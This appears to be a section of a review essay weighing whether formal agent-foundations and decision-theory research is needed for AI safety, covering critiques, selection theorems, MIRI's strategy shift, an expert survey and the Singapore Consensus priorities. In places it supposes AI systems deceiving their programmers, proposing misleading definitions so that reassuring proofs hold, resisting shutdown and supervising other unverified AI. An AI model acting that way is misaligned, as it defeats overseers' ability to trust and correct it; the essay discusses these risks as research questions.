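Rice and Manheim condense the case for prioritizing formal work into a logical formula. One of its conditions is that safety research on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. Someone who expects training, monitoring and interpretability to work well enough can therefore agree that people are confused about agency and still prefer to fund other work. Most people in the debate think several approaches are worth pursuing at once. That supports some funding for formal work, but not the much stronger claim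 that the theory must come first.

### Theory and trained networks

Daniel Dewey, who co-wrote the 2015 priorities paper, became one of the best-known critics of this formal work. In 2017, as a programme officer at the funder Open Philanthropy, Dewey wrote that Solomonoff's theory of prediction and AIXI were very close to the kind of result MIRI wanted, yet did not seem to have applied to real AI systems. Dewey also thought that descriptions of ideal reasoning might be too demanding to use in any practical system.

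The success of neural networks since then has strengthened this criticism. If the theory was meant to guide the design of AI systems, developers aren't using it that way. They adjust a language model's billions of parameters until its outputs score well, instead of writing a decision rule into it, and whatever rule the model follows is a by-product of that training.

But a theory can affect a trained system in other ways. Thornley's idea of an agent with no preference about how long it runs came from the formal study of incomplete preferences. Cullen and colleagues turned it into a reward scheme, which made two small language models less inclined to give something up to influence their own shutdown. The theory supplied the target that the models learned to approximate. Decision theory has also provided tests, such as Newcomb-like questions that show whether a model leans towards causal or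 evidential reasoning. Neither use makes the theory necessary, and the shutdown experiments were small, but both uses are counterexamples to the claim that such work never reaches a real system.

Another reply to Dewey is that a system may need a certain internal structure to be competent, whether or not its designers intended it. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves several results of this kind, called *selection theorems*. Earlier work had shown that an agent can act optimally by using a model of its world. Nayebi shows that an agent that performs well on average over a suitable range of tasks must have something like such a model.

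The proof treats predictions as bets. In a simplified version, an agent bets for or against an action having some effect, and wins 1 if it is right. If the effect has a probability of 0.7, betting on it wins 0.7 on average and betting against it wins 0.3, so an agent that chooses the wrong side wins 0.4 less on average. Suppose the wrong side is worse by at least 0.4 in every bet, and the agent averages only 0.02 less than it would by always choosing the right side. Then it chose the wrong side in at most 0.02 / 0.4 = 5% of the bets. Its choices therefore show, with few errors, which effects are more likely than not, and bets at other odds would give more precise estimates of the probabilities. An agent that bets this well must contain that information.

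An agent that sees only part of its surroundings also needs a memory. Two corridors may look identical to a robot, but if one leads to a charging point and the other to a staircase, the robot can bet well on what comes next only by remembering how it got there. An agent that faces a mixture of tasks must also track which kind of situation it is in. Nayebi does not assume that the agent is optimal, or that anyone gave it an explicit model.

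These theorems are good evidence that a general theory can describe both trained networks and designed agents. They do not show that a capable system has a utility function, or that it follows one decision theory rather than another. They also start from average performance, which reveals little about rare cases. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves an off switch, and an agent can lose at most 1 on any task. Handling every off switch as badly as possible then adds only 0.0001 to the agent's average loss. Premises 1 and 2 of the argument from testing are about such rare cases.

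Another possibility is that safety needs a theory of training rather than a theory of ideal agents. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues proposed a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a developer spreads 1,000 training episodes evenly over 10 environments, a habit that helps in only one of them has 100 chances to be reinforced. Over 100 environments, it has only 10 chances, while a strategy that helps in every environment has 1,000 in both cases.

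A theory like this addresses the question that Soares and Fallenstein postponed: why we should expect a practical system to do what its designers want. For a developer planning next month's training run, it is probably more useful than any result about ideal agents. But it can only predict which dispositions training will produce. A developer who could choose between a model that cooperates with its copies and one that doesn't would still need another way to decide which is safer.

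### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI itself moved away from the research in two steps. In 2016 it announced a second agenda, on machine learning, and planned to divide its time about equally between the two. The new agenda was meant for a future in which advanced AI came fairly soon and grew out of existing methods, and its problems were closer to practice. In one example, a cooking robot finds the fridge nearly empty and must decide whether the cat counts as food. One line of research would have the robot notice that its training leaves the question open and ask somebody. Another would have it interpret "food" cautiously and leave the cat alone without asking.

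MIRI still believed that a formal theory of reliable reasoning could allow very strong guarantees. It wrote that alignment without such a theory would be "a much more difficult task", which is a weaker claim than saying the theory must come first.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. It had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments needed to halt development of the most advanced systems.

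Critics can fairly treat this change as evidence that the work is slow, since the organisation that knew it best no longer expected it to be ready. The change is still consistent with the original argument. If designers need a theory before they can build safely, and the theory will not be ready, they should wait, as MIRI now asks them to. But the change undermines the practical case for studying decision theory as a way to make the next generation of systems safe. Anyone who already doubted the fifth premise can instead take ten years of slow progress as a reason to look for other grounds for confidence.

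### What people can leave to AI

Soares and Fallenstein expected AI to take over much of the work of computer science, and they concentrated on questions they thought people could not safely delegate. One of their reasons is that an AI system with an incentive to deceive its programmers cannot be relied on for safeguards against deception, or for anything else. Computer vision is safer to delegate to a capable system, partly because most agents have their own reasons to want better vision.

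Their other reason is that people have to know what to ask for, even from an honest system. Someone who understands ideal Bayesian reasoning can ask a machine for faster approximations to it and check the results. Before probability theory, one could have asked only for "good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and would have struggled to judge the answer. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a person who tests positive is ill is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891), or about 9%. Someone who didn't know the rule might accept a machine's answer of 90%.

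In 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and proof checkers often verified a version of the proof. This greatly weakens the worry about deception wherever people can state a question as a theorem, as they can for many properties of software, because the checker's result does not depend on who wrote the proof or why.

But a checker cannot verify that the definitions in a theorem mean what people want them to mean. Under utility indifference, for example, a correct proof that the agent will shut down when somebody presses its button does not cover software the agent writes for other machines. A dishonest system could exploit such gaps, just as the prosecutor exploited the choice of tests. Without asserting anything false, it could propose definitions that make a reassuring theorem true.

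People who check definitions do have some advantages. A definition is usually much shorter than the proofs that depend on it, and it is easier to test when proofs take little effort to produce. Before accepting a definition of "corrigible", researchers could ask a machine to derive its consequences in hundreds of small cases and look for absurd ones, such as the agent that builds an arm to press its own button. Duclaux and colleagues have already used machine-written proofs this way to correct a mistake by experts in open-source game theory.

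Some questions will remain even if machines can prove anything provable. Causal and functional decision theorists largely agree about what each theory recommends in the Bomb case, but still disagree about whether to take the box with the bomb in it. The best models now answer nearly all of DTBench's factual questions correctly, but the questions about which theory to follow have no answer key. If an AI system produced excellent arguments for one side, people would have to judge them unaided or with help from other systems that might share its bias, a situation Soares and Fallenstein wanted to avoid.

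### How experts rate the work

If formal work were necessary, one might expect specialists to rank it near the top. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security research between December 2024 and March 2025. They invited 515 people, of whom 53 rated at least one area. Each person rated areas within their own expertise from 1 to 5 on two questions:

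- *Importance*: would solving the area's main problems, and putting the solutions into practice, significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage?
- *Tractability*: would an extra $10 million over two years lead to significant, measurable progress?

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each question. Decision theory scored 3.7 × 3.2 = 11.84. The table gives results for the areas closest to the agendas' questions.

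| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Measuring and evaluating multi-agent systems | 4.43 | 4.14 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 6–7 |
| 11 | Safety and emergent behaviour in multi-agent interactions | 4.57 | 3.86 | 7 |
| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion | 4.43 | 3.80 | 5–7 |
| 18 | Network effects among agents | 4.33 | 3.83 | 6 |
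| 45 | Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| 53 | Decision theory and rational agency | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 |
| 54 | Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
| 59 | Embedded agency | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 |
| 64 | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 | 3.50 | 4–5 |
| 71 | Causal incentives | 2.90 | 2.90 | 10 |

The exact ranks mean little, because so few people rated each area. The top-ranked area, on how new capabilities emerge as models grow, had only three ratings for importance, all 5s. If one of those had been a 3, the area would have fallen to sixth. If a single rater had given decision theory two more points on each scale, it would have risen from 53rd to 43rd.

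O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their two-year, $10 million framing puts long-term research at a disadvantage. This could explain a low score for tractability, particularly since the ratings predate the AI proofs of 2026, which have made theorems much easier to prove. It does not explain the scores for importance, because respondents rated importance on the assumption that researchers had already solved the area's problems. Someone who thought decision theory necessary for safe AI should have given it a 5. The average was 3.7, between "neutral" and "agree", among respondents who had chosen the theoretical foundations of safety as an area of their expertise.

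The average may hide disagreement among the raters. They disagreed more about verifiable architectures, the area that includes the guaranteed-safe designs of Dalrymple and colleagues, than about any other area in the survey. Some evidently thought it among the most valuable research in the field, while others thought it nearly worthless.

The multi-agent topics ranked high, but this supports game theory less than it seems to, because the raters favoured measuring, securing and monitoring groups of AI systems. Mechanism design, the more theoretical approach to the same systems, ranked 64th and scored below the midpoint of the importance scale, although only five people rated it.

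### The Singapore priorities of 2025 and 2026

International statements of research priorities are another way to see what happened to the questions from 2015. More than 100 people from 11 countries took part in the meeting that produced the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), and a second meeting in May 2026 led to an updated edition. Russell and Tegmark helped steer both, so the agendas' questions had well-placed advocates.

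| Question from 2015 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| How to trust a system that modifies itself | Research on whether self-improving systems keep their goals | Research on verifying AI systems that supervise other AI systems |
| How to get formal guarantees | Headings for safety by design and for formal verification | One shorter heading for quantitative verification |
| How agents should deal with one another | Tests of groups of agents, and theory of how ideal agents reason about games | A heading for trustworthy interaction among agents |
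| How to learn what people value | Assistance games, in which a system infers a person's goals | Assistance games |
| How to make agents accept shutdown | Research on corrigibility | Tests of whether models resist shutdown |
| How to reason with limited computation or under logical uncertainty | No heading | No heading |

The largest change concerns control. In 2025 the contributors listed "corrigibility and agent foundations research" among the ways to control very capable systems, and asked for both theory and experiments. They also called for stronger theoretical foundations for advanced agents. The same part of the 2026 edition contains neither request. It covers ways weaker systems could oversee stronger ones, and AI systems without goals of their own that could block an agent's unsafe actions.

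Formal verification fared somewhat better. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* says it gives a complete guarantee under stated assumptions, and separately lists designs that might be safe by construction. The 2026 edition keeps the goal of quantitative guarantees but says current methods are neither common nor practical for the most advanced systems. Multi-agent questions became more prominent. The contributors add that techniques for getting agents to cooperate have not yet moved from academic research into the most advanced systems.

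The 2026 contributors had urgent practical problems to deal with, after a year in which misuse grew and companies deployed autonomous agents widely, so leaving the theory out doesn't show that they thought it was worthless. But a group that believed the theory had to come first would be unlikely to drop it as capabilities advanced.

Of the 2015 questions, trust between systems has become the most pressing because developers already use AI to supervise other AI, including in safety evaluations. Nobody has verified that the supervisors are themselves aligned, which the 2026 contributors call a core research gap. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked how an agent could approve a successor whose actions it could not predict. Developers now routinely approve systems whose actions they cannot predict, mostly based on tests.
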